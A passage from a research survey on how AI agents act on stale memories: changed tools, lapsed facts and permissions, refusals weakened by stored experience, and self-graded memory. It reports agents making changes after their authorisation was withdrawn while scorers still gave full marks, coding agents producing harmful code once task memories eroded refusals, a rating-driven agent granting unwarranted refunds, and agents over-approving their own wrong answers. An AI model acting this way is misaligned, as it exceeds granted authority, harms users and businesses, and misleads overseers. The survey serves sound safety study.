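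Agents copy the whole procedure they are shown, including the step of reading back what they wrote. With the hand-written history, 84% read back after their first write, compared with 30% after their own earlier task. When Xu and colleagues deleted the read-back from the hand-written history, that share fell to 17% and the loss grew to about 36 points. The read-back therefore accounts for most of the difference between the two histories, but the hand-written history still understated the problem somewhat without it, and it isn't clear why.

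A benchmark with tidy hand-written histories could therefore miss about four fifths of the effect. If agents copy checks as readily as calls, a memory system could reduce the effect by storing a read-back as part of every successful procedure, which later agents would probably repeat without being told to.

### Changes that produce visible failures

A silent change is the hardest case. In two other studies, an agent could notice the tool changes as soon as it made a call.

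*Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) adapts the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which people sort cards by a rule that changes without warning. The agent schedules meetings using three groups of tools that do the same job, but only one group works at a time. The test switches which group works at set points in a conversation of up to 90 turns. It doesn't announce the switch, but a call to the wrong group returns a failure. Ye ran the models in Hermes Agent, a full "harness" (the software around a model that runs its tools and keeps its history).

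The main measure is the product of the shares of calls that go to the working group after each change:

$$\Phi=\prod_{k=1}^{K}s_k$$

If half the calls go to the right group after each of two changes, $\Phi=0.5\times0.5=0.25$. A low score doesn't necessarily mean the agent failed, because it may call the working group along with others. GPT-5.5 averaged 0.14 but completed 87% of turns after a switch to a group that had never worked before. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 99%, in a smaller sample of six runs. The smaller Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite completed 39%, mostly because it didn't call the working group at all.

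An agent may keep its routine even when it can see that its tools have failed. In one run, DeepSeek-V4-Pro settled on its first tool group and ignored two tool changes. It wrote "All failed" in its reasoning, then took a meeting time from a time-zone tool and drafted the message anyway. It kept to this routine for all 25 turns after the second change. In a small follow-up, more informative failure messages, which described the tool as temporarily unavailable, made almost no difference to $\Phi$.

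The stronger models did better when the prompt included a short policy of reusing whatever had just succeeded and switching groups as soon as something failed. GPT-5.5 rose from 0.14 to 0.86 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro from 0.38 to 0.74, while two weaker models barely changed. This policy would not help in the calendar case, because the call with "attendees" appears to succeed, so an agent following the policy would keep using it.

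*ScrambleToolBench* (Toh, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) gives agents 28 tools with meaningless names, such as "fn_3d8a", and no documentation. The agent has to learn what each tool does by trying it while solving five tasks in a row. In one condition, a quarter of the names are swapped between tools after each task. An outdated call then runs a different tool, and the agent can tell this from the error or the output.

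Across fifteen models, the share of runs that completed all five tasks fell from 32% with fixed names to 23% with changing ones. The effect varied widely by model. Claude Sonnet 5 completed every run in both conditions, while Qwen 3.6 27B fell from 55% to 25%. Success also took more actions, with Gemini 3.1 Pro going from 81 to about 152 per completed run.

Much of that extra work was avoidable. Suppose an agent's notes say that tool A reads files, B lists folders and C tests a connection. The agent calls A to read a file but gets a list of folders. B used to list folders, so the agent should try B next. If B now tests the connection, the agent should try C, which used to do that. In the benchmark, seven names move in one circle, so this method finds any lost tool with at most six extra calls if the agent's notes were complete and current before the change. On average, a task would need about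 four. The agents generally searched through the tools instead, although Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 5 had also failed to map every tool before the first change.

In this benchmark, Toh and colleagues gave four models a memory in the form of a structured record of tools and task recipes, which raised task completion under changing tool names by an average of 14 points. Three quarters of the record stayed valid after each change, and a wrong entry became apparent at the first call. Memory could still entrench old beliefs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made 2.76 calls per task to outdated names with the record and 2.38 without it, though its completion rate rose from 35% to 60%.

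### Changes across whole sets of tools

Real updates often add, remove and reorganise several tools at once. *The World Won't Stay Still* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026) presents ProEvolve, a system that generates linked versions of an online shop and an airline booking service. Starting from a shop with 51 tools, it first adds a capability such as paying in instalments, then adds shortcuts between existing functions, then removes some tools. Fifty sequences of updates to the shop produced 200 versions and 3,000 tasks.

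The removals hurt performance the most. GPT-5's success rate was 56% on the original shop, 77% with the shortcuts and 45% after the removals. Its tool calls per task rose from 8.1 on the original shop to 20.6 after the removals, partly because it kept retrying tools that no longer existed. These comparisons are less controlled than those in *Experience Rot* because ProEvolve also generates new tasks for each version, which may explain some of the difference.

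Li and colleagues then gave agents either full records or summaries of their work on earlier versions. Most models made fewer tool calls but succeeded no more often, and some did worse. DeepSeek-V3.2 improved with both kinds of record but made more calls. Claude Opus 4.5 improved with full records and got worse with summaries. Li and colleagues suggest that the summaries made it seem that removed tools were still available. Xu and colleagues, by contrast, found that notes do less harm than a full conversation. The findings may differ because agents in the calendar study could copy an exact call from the conversation, while a shop agent may need the details of a full record to judge which steps still apply. Neither study tested this explanation.

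*MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses 123 real servers that offer tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to software. A language model rewrote the servers' code over five rounds, choosing from eleven kinds of change. GPT-5.4's score for completing tasks fell from 7.23 out of 10 on the original servers to 6.24 on the rewritten ones. Adding a memory module raised its score on the rewritten servers to 6.71, which appears at first to contradict the case against old experience.

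The agents in the main comparison had no earlier experience of the original servers, so their trouble came from reading the new definitions, not from stale memory. In one run, a train-ticket tool had gained optional filters for minimum and maximum price, and GPT-5.4 set both to zero and found no trains. The language model that rewrote the servers also had instructions to keep old usage working, so repeating an old call should have worked in most cases. Liu and colleagues don't report which version of the servers the memory came from. If it came from the rewritten servers, the result agrees with Xu and colleagues, whose agents also did better with valid experience.

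Part of the fall in scores may come from how Liu and colleagues chose the tasks. They checked each task by having an agent attempt it with the original tools, which favours tasks that suit those tools. In a separate test with real older versions of the servers, GPT-5.4 scored 6.63, compared with 7.56 on the current ones. Scores fell with the older tools too, which suggests that a mismatch between task and tools matters more than novelty.

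Their survey of 515 servers indicates how often an agent might need to check its stored tool usage. Between the first and latest published versions, developers modified 32.5% of the original tools and removed 22.1%.

### Why the results differ

| Study | What changed | What an outdated call usually produced | Effect of earlier experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | One field, value or meaning | Normal acceptance | Success fell well below that of agents without experience |
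| Ye | Which tools work | A failure message | Strong models kept finding the working tools; weaker ones often didn't |
| Toh and colleagues | Names of a quarter of the tools | An error or another tool's output | Structured memory raised completion by 14 points |
| Li and colleagues | Tools added, reorganised and removed | Failed calls, after removals | Usually fewer calls, but no better success |
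| Liu and colleagues | Tools, fields and descriptions | Mostly a correct result | Memory raised the score, but from an unknown version |

Memory seems to do the most harm when the service accepts outdated usage. *Accepted but Wrong* (2026), a study of code repairs, cites a finding by Kraishan that fits this pattern. Agents flag plausible wrong values far less often than explicit errors. The studies differ in models, tasks and scoring, so comparing them can't prove that memory does more harm when the service accepts outdated usage. The direct test would be to rerun the calendar experiment with a service that rejects unknown fields, a design Xu and colleagues mention but didn't test. The result would matter in practice because SilentProbe found that four of five live endpoints ignored an undeclared field.

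Agents that store procedures can perform worse after a change even when the change is visible. Xu and colleagues cite SKILL.nb, where agents with workflow memories lost 11 to 14 points when a web interface changed. *When Nothing Announces the Change* (2026) describes the WK-Drift benchmark, where stale procedural memory could lower performance even though agents received a description of each change. The paper's own benchmark, StaleWorld, changes the databases behind several applications without notice. It includes a stable control so that researchers can separate the effect of the change from the task's difficulty.

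### What nobody has tested yet

None of these experiments used the strongest models available in December 2026. Xu and colleagues chose mostly small or fast models, and the frontier models in Ye's test could see the failures. More capable models may check more often. But success in *Experience Rot* depended on whether a model read back its result. Training and instructions partly determine whether a model does this, so greater capability alone may not be enough.

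Harnesses with their own verification could also change the results. The six models ran in a minimal loop that only passed calls and results back and forth. A harness that inspects every write would do automatically what the read-back instruction achieved, and might need fewer model calls if ordinary code can make the comparison.

The histories were also short. The longest had ten earlier tasks, all of one kind and all successful, while an agent in an office may have months of mixed work behind it, including failures and earlier updates. Experience with several changes might make an agent more careful, but hundreds of successes could make it even less careful. Real updates also tend to change several details together, and one visible error might prompt the agent to check the rest.

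The largest safety gap is irreversible actions. The read-back remedy depends on the agent being able to correct its mistakes, as it can with a calendar entry. In 84% of the runs with the read-back instruction, the agent's first write still used the old form, and the agent repaired it afterwards. If that write had deleted a file or paid a supplier, the repair would have come too late. Putting the current documentation in the task message cut outdated first writes from 80% to 1%, but that works only if somebody has written down what changed.

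## Experiments on lapsed facts, lapsed constraints and weakened refusals

Agents also store conclusions about their users, their own permissions and the requests they should refuse. The experiments on facts, constraints and permissions mostly concern decisions that have gone stale, while those on refusals and self-graded memories mostly concern decisions that were poor from the start. (Attackers can also plant false memories, but none of these failures needs an attacker.)

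### Facts that lapse without anyone saying so

People rarely announce that something they said months ago is no longer true. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an assistant that they cycle to work every day and later mentions breaking a leg playing basketball. The second message doesn't mention cycling, but an assistant planning the user's commute that week should not suggest the bike.

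They built a benchmark of 400 such scenarios, each with an old and a new statement among up to 150,000 tokens of mostly unrelated conversation. In half of them, both statements concern the same fact, such as a user who lived in Seattle and is now setting up utilities for a flat in Portland. In the other half, a change in one fact undermines another, as the broken leg does with the commute. Each scenario comes with three questions:

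1. Does the user still cycle to work? This tests whether the model notices that the old belief is outdated.
2. Since the user cycles every day, can you write a bike maintenance plan? A good answer rejects the assumption.
3. Can you suggest a commute for this week? A good answer takes the injury into account without a reminder.

The table shows the share of good answers, averaged over the two kinds of scenario. The last two rows show memory systems running on GPT-4o-mini.

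| Model or system | Notices | Rejects assumption | Acts unprompted | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.5% | 22.0% | 63.0% | 55.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 59.0% | 3.8% | 31.0% | 31.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 33.0% | 1.5% | 32.8% | 22.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.0% | 2.0% | 23.0% | 15.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 28.8% | 0.5% | 14.5% | 14.6% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 14.8% | 0.8% | 14.0% | 9.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 19.8% | 0.0% | 6.3% | 8.7% |
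| MiniMax-M2.5 | 8.0% | 3.3% | 5.3% | 5.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 6.3% | 0.0% | 1.5% | 2.6% |
| LightMem | 37.0% | 0.8% | 15.5% | 17.8% |
| CUPMem | 90.0% | 76.5% | 37.5% | 68.0% |

The second column is the most worrying for cached decisions. Gemini 3.1 Pro usually knew that a fact was outdated when asked directly, but in most cases it went along with the fact when the question assumed it. A stored plan also assumes that its premises are still true, so an agent that follows one faces much the same risk.

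Memory software didn't solve the problem. Four memory systems scored between 5% and 8%, slightly worse than GPT-4o-mini without any of them. A fifth, LightMem, did better. Its logs show that it retrieved the new statement 77.5% of the time for the first two questions, but even then 99% of its answers to the second question were wrong. The errors began when LightMem stored the new statement. The old statement was among the closest matches in 60.5% of cases, but LightMem marked only 3.3% of those old statements for updating.

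Chao and colleagues built a prototype, CUPMem, in which a model decides, whenever new information arrives, whether each related older entry still holds, has lapsed, has been replaced or has become uncertain. It also searches connected topics, so an injury prompts a review of commuting habits. CUPMem raised GPT-4o-mini's overall score from 8.7% to 68%, but GPT-4o-mini still acted on the change unprompted far less often than Gemini 3.1 Pro did without CUPMem.

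Some scenarios require a debatable inference. In one, a user who has settled in Portland later finds a bark scorpion in a boot, driven indoors by dry heat. The model is scored on inferring that the user no longer lives in Portland, but the user might be on holiday. Low scores on linked facts may therefore partly reflect reasonable caution.

### Updated memory, outdated behaviour

An assistant can have the current fact in memory and still plan around the old one. Sun and He (2026), in *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not*, trace part of the problem to how software checks answers. The usual check extracts the claims in a draft and compares each with the evidence. If a user has moved from Seattle to Austin, a list of weekend ideas can still be based on living in Seattle without stating that the user lives there, so the check finds no claim to reject.

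When GPT-5.5 did the checking, it found the outdated premise in 88% of cases where the question asked about the fact directly and in all cases where the question assumed it. It found the premise in only 38% of open-ended requests, and adding examples or asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered that rate to 13%.

Sun and He therefore also check in the other direction, with a system that lists what has changed about the user and tests the draft against each change. On STALE, checking in both directions raised the score from 39.5% to 68.6%. The score rose to 73.6% when the system also had to support each change with two dated quotations, the newer one contradicting the older. Code can verify the quotations and their order, but not that the newer statement replaces the older one.

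The full system needed six extra model calls per question and added about five seconds. It also rewrote 80% of answers in conversations where nothing had changed, mostly by adding unnecessary questions to the user. A version that only made repairs rewrote 3% and still scored 72.3%, which seems a much better tradeoff. On a harder set of 120 scenarios, the system did not improve results.

This result matters for finding stale plans by reading them. The backup routine is an extreme case because its text contains no claim about a second copy. A reviewer would first have to know that the company has stopped renting the server, then check which routines depended on it.

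### Inherited constraints and a limited number of checks

Some memory systems link each note to the record it is based on, so an agent can check whether the note still holds. An agent with hundreds of notes can't check them all. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (Nakayashiki, 2026) tested which notes agents choose to check.

In the main scenario, an agent inherits six one-line notes from a company whose figures are falling. One note records that a targeted discount hurt customer retention and prohibits using it again. A newer record has withdrawn the prohibition, but nobody has updated the note. The agent can look up the sources of two notes. A competitor then cuts its price for the second time, which makes the discount tempting. The agent has to choose among five actions.

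Six models from Anthropic and OpenAI followed an outdated prohibition in a note in 77.3% of episodes. A single request would have let them discover that it was outdated, but they looked up the note's source only about 20% of the time. When Nakayashiki removed the prohibition and left the rest of the note, the models looked up the source 67% of the time. They apparently check a firm rule less often than a plain observation.

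Agents that checked the prohibition acted on what they found. In the outdated scenario, all 32 that chose to check it made the decision the current record supported, compared with 2 of the 118 that didn't. When Nakayashiki replaced one of the agent's two checks with a check of the prohibition, correct decisions rose from 34 to 145 out of 150. Across ten other models, the same change raised correct decisions from 92 to 247 out of 250.

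A separate experiment varied the number of checks:

| Checks allowed | Agents checked the prohibition | Expected if choosing at random | Gain in correct decisions from guaranteeing that check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3% | 16.7% | Not reported |
| 2 | 17.0% | 33.3% | 76.7 points |
| 3 | 41.7% | 50.0% | 54.0 points |
| 4 | 88.7% | 66.7% | 10.7 points |

The problem nearly disappears with four checks for six notes. But most real stores are large, so the rows with one or two checks are probably closer to practice.

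Showing the date of the latest source record beside each note didn't measurably help. This fits the calendar experiment, where a version label on a memory file had only a small effect. A one-sentence instruction to prefer notes that state a limit on an action the agent is considering raised correct decisions from 16 out of 150 to all 150. The test suited this instruction because the outdated note did limit the tempting action. In a larger store of notes, agents following the instruction might use up their checks on limits that are still in force.

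The agent in this scenario is too cautious, since it passes up a discount it is allowed to offer. A control condition produced the opposite and more dangerous error. When the prohibition was still in force but the note left it out, agents chose the prohibited discount in 32 of 150 episodes in one run and 35 of 150 in another. An incomplete summary of the record can cause this failure even when circumstances haven't changed.

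### Permissions that outlive their reason

A stored permission is somebody else's decision, and the agent can't renew it by reasoning. Researchers have rarely studied such permissions. Ding and colleagues found that only 72 of the 435 works they surveyed dealt with authority at all.

A permission can lapse because the step it was given for has ended or because the agent holding it has changed. *Lingering Authority* (2026) describes coding agents that get access to a file for one step of a task and keep it after that step is finished. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) examines whether an old authorisation should still count once the agent has a new model or different memories. Organisations often give agents more freedom after good performance, but after such a change that record may in effect belong to a different agent.

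Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, tested whether agents notice when their permission lapses during a task. The agent's task is to read an approval, prepare a change to a service and then make the change. Its instructions allow the change only while the approval and its conditions hold. Partway through, the owner withdraws the approval or alters something it depended on. The agent gets no signal in one version, a notice with the result of the preparation step in another, and a tool for looking up the current status in a third. The table shows how many of 36 runs ended with an unauthorised change.

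| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 0 | 22 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 | 10 | 32 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 | 15 | 26 |

(Fable has fewer runs because its provider's security filter blocked the rest.)

The first column is a little unfair to the models because they could not have discovered 22 of the 36 changes without a signal. An ordinary read would have revealed the other 14, but the four models with complete data still went ahead in 8 to 13 of those cases. The status tool helped only models that used it. GPT-5.6 Sol looked up the status after the change in 34 runs, Sonnet in 12 and Qwen in none.

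Notices worked much better in this experiment than in Xu and colleagues', where an announcement in the tools' descriptions barely helped. Here the notice appeared in a result the agent was about to use, and the instructions had already explained why it mattered. The studies differ in other ways too, but together they suggest that an announcement should appear when the agent is about to act.

A task's score may not show that the agent acted on a lapsed permission. Santos-Grueiro added a revocable permission to three customer-service tasks from an existing benchmark and withdrew it just before the agent's first change. All the models except Qwen made the unauthorised change in every run, and the official scorer gave them full marks because it checked only the database. When the service itself checked the permission at the moment of the change, it blocked all of these changes.

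Commercial products have had related faults. Santos-Grueiro examined 17 security advisories for Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code. In five, an approval stayed in effect after something it relied on had changed. For instance, a user could approve running a script, and the approval still applied after someone had rewritten the script. In the other twelve, nothing had changed, and the product did something the approval had never covered.

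*ResidualAuth* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) shows that an accurate list of current permissions isn't enough to determine who keeps access after a permission is withdrawn. Suppose a company lets agent A export data, A passes that permission on to agent B, and the company later withdraws A's permission. B must then stop exporting, unless the company had also given B permission directly. But the list from before the withdrawal shows only that A and B may both export, whether or not B had direct permission.

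The number of such hidden differences grows quickly. Suppose $N$ agents each receive permission from the one before, starting with the company. Anyone in the chain could also have granted permission directly to someone further down. There are

$$m=\frac{N(N-1)}{2}$$

possible extra grants of this kind, and none of them alters who currently has access. Any of them can settle a later case, however, so $2^m$ different histories share one list of current permissions but require different treatment in future. For ten agents, $m$ is 45. A system that must always be right has to preserve all 45 of these yes-or-no facts.

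Choi and colleagues tested four open models on pairs of histories like the one with A and B. A model had to get both members of a pair right, so always answering "allow" scored zero. Given only a short extract of the events, the models solved at most 2 of 16 pairs. When they were also given a trusted statement of the current decision, they solved 15 or 16. An agent should therefore check with the system that keeps the permissions each time instead of relying on its notes.

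That advice applies to automatic checks. Asking a person each time can make matters worse, because people get tired of approving. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that they then grant broad "remember my approval" permissions, which are the most likely to stay in force after the reason for them has lapsed.

### Refusals that weaken as experience accumulates

When a stored decision was poor from the start, no notice of a change will ever expose it.

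The best-known evidence comes from Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*. They gave a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B three rounds of ordinary software repairs, after which it stored a summary of the strategies that had worked. They then asked it to write harmful code, with those strategies in its prompt. Its refusal rate fell from 99.4% without the memory to 54.4% with it, and the share of requests for which it produced working harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. With the memory, it neither refused nor succeeded on the remaining quarter of requests.

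The model's weights hadn't changed, and nobody had stored a decision to accept harmful requests. The most likely explanation is that the strategies described how to complete programming tasks, and their presence made a harmful request look like another task to complete.

In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found the same effect in seven models whose experience came entirely from harmless tasks. The table shows how often four of the models carried out harmful requests before and after gaining that experience.

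| Model | Web tasks | Household robot tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% → 50% | 21.2% → 29.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 17% → 23% | 30.1% → 39.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% → 61% | 24.5% → 36.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% → 53% | 25.3% → 28.6% |

The rates rose for every model on all three benchmarks. To check whether longer prompts were the cause, Zhao and colleagues replaced the memories with extra instructions of the same length. On the web tasks, the rates then stayed within three points of their starting values. Retrieving more memories at once made behaviour worse, even though each was harmless by itself.

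They also inspected the cases that had turned from safe to unsafe. Most involved memories of general procedures, such as "open, then place", or of actions that are normally fine but dangerous in some settings, such as lighting something in a house. But in 18% to 39% of the household cases, the memory had mainly corrected the format of the agent's output. Those agents had been "safe" before only because they failed to carry out the task properly, so part of the increase in unsafe cases came from greater competence rather than less caution.

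Storing refusals as well reduced the unsafe behaviour, but agents then refused more harmless requests. They seem to have copied whichever response they were shown. All seven models date from 2025 or earlier, so the size of the effect in current models is uncertain.

### How a record of success becomes a shortcut

Shao and colleagues also let a customer-service agent learn from ratings over 100 simulated rounds. Its behaviour was stable until it granted an unreasonable refund, sometime between rounds 50 and 60, and received a high rating. By round 60 its safety had collapsed. The steps are simple:

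1. The agent gives a refund, and the customer rates it highly.
2. The memory keeps the refund and the rating, but nothing about whether the customer was entitled to the money.
3. A similar request arrives, and the software retrieves that success.
4. The agent gives another refund because refunds have worked, without considering whether this one is due.
5. The new customer is pleased too, which adds a second success to the record.

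Nothing in this loop measures the shop's interests. The ratings are good evidence of what pleases customers, but the agent treats them as evidence of what it should do. The generous agent's rule was never correct, unlike the limit in the stale refund routine, and every use makes the record seem to support it more strongly.

Shao and colleagues wrote 40 further histories in which past ratings favoured a bad choice. In a medical example, reassurance and breathing exercises had received good feedback, and Gemini 2.5 Pro offered the same to a patient who had been shot. Across the models tested, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet, an average of 71.8% of responses followed the record against the interests of the user or the company, compared with none when the models had no memory. The researchers designed the histories to mislead, so these figures give little indication of how often such histories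 arise.

Telling agents that their memories were "for reference only" and that they must decide independently cut the average from 71.8% to 51.4%. The same approach raised the coding agent's refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below its original level.

Saved tools had similar problems. In 25 pairs of tasks, an agent could create a tool for a harmless job and then reuse it in a riskier one. On average, 65.5% of the second tasks ended unsafely. Sometimes the tool was insecure from the start, and sometimes it was sound but the agent left out a check that the new task needed. One agent took a tool that removed names and telephone numbers from customer records and reused it on medical records, where the remaining ages and postcodes could identify patients.

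### Errors that agents copy and then approve

In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025), Xiong, Lin and colleagues found that the more a new task resembles a stored one, the more the agent's output resembles the stored output, whether or not that output was right. They called this copying behaviour "experience-following". They compared four policies for adding memories to three agents, all running on GPT-4o-mini. The figures are success rates.

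| What the agent added to its memory | Health-record questions | Driving | Detecting network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every completed task | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Tasks that a model approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Tasks checked against the correct answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Storing everything in memory led to worse performance than adding nothing. To test whether copied errors caused this, Xiong and colleagues replaced the outputs in the driving agent's retrieved memories with correct ones. Performance improved immediately, and the improvement grew over time for the agent that stored everything, because without the corrections each copied error became an example for later tasks.

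They also tried deleting memories whose past uses had gone badly. On the network task, this raised accuracy from 63.3% to 67.7% when past uses were judged against the correct answers. When a model judged them instead, accuracy fell from 60.7% to 53.1%. The rule also averages over a memory's whole history, so it has the same weakness against stale memories as a vote counter.

Most deployed agents have no known correct answers to check against, so a model has to grade what goes into memory. *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models approve their own wrong answers to factual questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 approved 31% of its wrong answers, GPT-5.4 41% and GPT-5.4-mini 54%.

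They model what happens when the agent then learns from those answers. Let $p$ be the share of trusted memories that are wrong. The agent's error rate rises with it:

$$e(p)=e_0+\kappa p$$

Here $e_0$ is the error rate with a clean memory, and $\kappa$ measures how strongly bad memories affect behaviour. If the agent approves a share $\ell$ of its wrong answers and a share $s$ of its right ones, the share of newly trusted memories that are wrong is

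$$q(p)=\frac{e(p)\,\ell}{e(p)\,\ell+(1-e(p))\,s}$$

The memory settles where $q(p)=p$. Suppose an agent is wrong 40% of the time with a clean memory and approves 40% of its wrong answers and 90% of its right ones. If memories had no effect on later answers, 23% of the answers it approved would be wrong. With $\kappa=0.38$, the value that Asadolahi and colleagues measured on a database task, that share rises to 33%, and the agent's overall error rate rises from 40% to about 53%.

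A stronger judge did little to correct the grades. Asadolahi and colleagues had other models regrade Haiku's memories and lowered the scores of those the new judge doubted. The correlation between score and correctness rose only from 0.22 to 0.32 with GPT-5.4 as the judge, and to 0.27 at best with a panel of three GPT-5.4 models, because the judges tended to make the same mistakes as Haiku. A checker that looked up outside evidence raised it to 0.81 because its errors were unrelated to Haiku's.

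Self-graded memory can still be better than none. On the database task, an agent without memory was right 52.4% of the time, compared with 54.0% for one that graded its own memories. Correcting the inflated grades, without using the correct answers, raised accuracy to 56.9%.

Inflated grades would also weaken the defences against stale decisions. Zhou and colleagues' change detector is triggered by failures, and a detector that relied on these models' own grades would miss 31% to 54% of them.

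## Decisions trained into a model's weights

Developers can also train a decision into a model's weights. If that decision becomes stale, people can't look it up as they could in a file or database.

### How a model learns to skip its reasoning

Distillation, which trains a model to skip the reasoning behind its answers, commonly has four steps:

1. Give a model many questions and have it reason about each one several times.
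2. Keep the answers that pass a filter. If nobody knows the right answers, the filter can be agreement, which keeps an answer only if most of the attempts reached it.
3. Throw away the reasoning.
4. Train the model on the remaining pairs of questions and answers.

In symbols, the training looks for weights $\theta$ that maximise

$$\sum_{i\in K}\log p_\theta(y_i\mid x_i)$$

where $K$ is the set of questions that passed the filter, $x_i$ is a question and $y_i$ is its answer. The reasoning that led from $x_i$ to $y_i$ doesn't appear in the formula, so nothing in the training rewards the model for keeping it.

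Early tests in 2024 with Llama-2-70B-chat had mixed results. When asked to join the last letters of two words, the model got 30% right answering directly and 44.5% when it first rephrased the question. After distillation, it got 98% right answering directly, or 87.5% if the training data had not gone through the agreement filter. But the method worked poorly on school maths problems, which seem to need written steps.

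Stronger models may be better at skipping steps. *Teach Small Models to Reason by Curriculum Distillation* (Jiang, Lu and colleagues) reports that models trained to reason can solve hard problems with almost as little computation as models that answer directly, and still outperform them. Weaker models' performance collapses when they have to rely on their own reasoning, and distilling a strong model directly into a weak one often fails.

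Like any test run when a decision is stored, the agreement filter can't detect that the decision will later become outdated. A shop's agent that considers an $80 refund eight times under a $100 limit will probably approve it all eight times, so the approval would pass the filter even if the shop later lowered the limit below $80.

### Keeping the shortcut as text

A developer can avoid repeating much of the reasoning without training the shortcut into the weights. In *Metacognitive Reuse*, Didolkar, Ballas and colleagues (2025) had a model solve maths problems, review its own solutions and write a handbook of reusable "behaviours", each with a name and a one-line instruction.

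One problem asks for the chance that two dice give a product that is a multiple of 5. This happens if either die shows a 5, but adding the two chances counts a double 5 twice. The handbook has an entry for this, which tells the model to add the chances and subtract the overlap:

$$\frac16+\frac16-\frac1{36}=\frac{11}{36}$$

With relevant entries in the prompt, models used up to 46% fewer tokens in their reasoning and were about as accurate or more so.

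Didolkar and colleagues then trained the same shortcuts into other models. They had a teacher model solve problems with the handbook, then trained four student models on its solutions. The students were not given the handbook, but they did better on competition maths at nearly every length limit than students trained on ordinary solutions. They still wrote out some reasoning, so this method hides less of the reasoning than training on answers alone.

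The teacher's solutions weren't filtered for correctness, and only 44.4% of them matched the reference answers, compared with 42.7% of the ordinary solutions. This did no obvious damage here, apparently because the students learned useful ways of working even from solutions with wrong final answers. Training on unfiltered solutions would be much worse for an agent that makes payments.

Someone can delete a wrong entry from the handbook, but not from the weights of the trained student models. Their training also avoided the harder problem of decisions going out of date, because the rule for the probability of overlapping events will never change.

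### An earlier proposal for aligning AI

Distillation is also one half of iterated distillation and amplification, an older idea for keeping powerful AI aligned with human intentions. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed this method, also called iterated amplification, which trains a model on hard problems by combining solutions to easier ones.

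*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) sets out a simple form of it. A human answers a question with help from a model $M$, and this slow combination is called $\text{Amp}(M)$. Developers then train the model to imitate the combination and repeat the process with the improved model:

$$M_{k+1}\approx\text{Amp}(M_k)$$

To decide on a refund, the human might ask the model for the current limit, the customer's history and the name of the manager on duty, then combine the answers. The next model learns to give the final decision in one step.

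The fast copy may not keep the slow process's values in new situations. For example, the human might approve refunds because the customers are entitled to them, but in the training examples the entitled customers are also the ones who complain. A copy that pays whoever complains would make the same decisions as the human on those examples. The difference would show only when someone complained without being entitled to a refund. By then the copy may be helping to produce the training data for the next model.

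The 2020 proposal therefore adds oversight, in which $\text{Amp}(M)$ inspects $M$ whenever the model changes. This is a sensible check on whether training has distorted the copy. It would miss a decision that became outdated because the refund limit changed between training runs, since that change wouldn't trigger an inspection.

### What disappears with the text

Suppose the shop trains its agent on 5,000 past refund decisions, all made before the limit fell from $100 to $50 in June. An employee could find and correct the limit in a written skill, but the trained model has no written limit to correct or date to check. In partial evaluation terms, the shop has specialised its procedure to the $100 limit and no longer has a readable program.

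Asking the model for the limit doesn't show which limit it will apply, because an agent can state the new limit and still act on the old one. A monitor that reads the agent's reasoning would find little evidence of which limit the agent used, since the reasoning may consist only of the word "approve".

The shop can keep some of this information outside the model by storing each training example with the version of the policy it was based on. It can then work out which decisions the June change affects, but it would still have to retrain the model or override it.

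### Withdrawn functions in code models

The best evidence on staleness in weights comes from models that write software. Programs rely on libraries of ready-made functions, which maintainers keep changing. Before removing an old function, maintainers usually mark it as deprecated, meaning that it still runs but programmers should stop using it. PyTorch, a machine learning library, deprecated its function gels in favour of lstsq in 2019, then deprecated lstsq in favour of linalg.lstsq in 2021.

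Models learn most of this outdated content from other people's code, not from being trained on their own past reasoning. The evidence therefore shows how outdated content in weights behaves, regardless of its source.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Meet Library Evolution*, gave seven models 28,125 unfinished pieces of real code in which the next step called for either a deprecated function or its replacement. Most of the time, the models wrote something else. When a model chose one of the two, it chose the deprecated function 25% to 38% of the time. This rate was 70% to 90% when the surrounding code was written for the deprecated function, and 9% to 18% when it was up to date.

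The weights held both versions, and the context determined which one the models favored. The six open models assigned a higher probability to the old function in old code and to the new function in new code. This suggests that agents maintaining old software are most at risk of using outdated functions. Agents in the calendar experiment similarly copied the outdated call from their own conversation. The models also did worse when the change was small. For example, they often missed PyTorch's replacements, many of which had only moved to a different part of the library.

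Another test is to name a version of a library and ask for code that works with it. *GitChameleon* (2024) did this with 116 Python problems. GPT-4o solved 39.9% of them within ten attempts, according to *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (2026). *GitChameleon 2.0* (Misra, Islah and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to 328 problems, mostly about versions that the models had probably seen in training. The best models solved 48% to 51%. In one failure, GPT-4o-mini wrote code for a chart using a setting called "bw", which the requested version of the library had replaced with two others.

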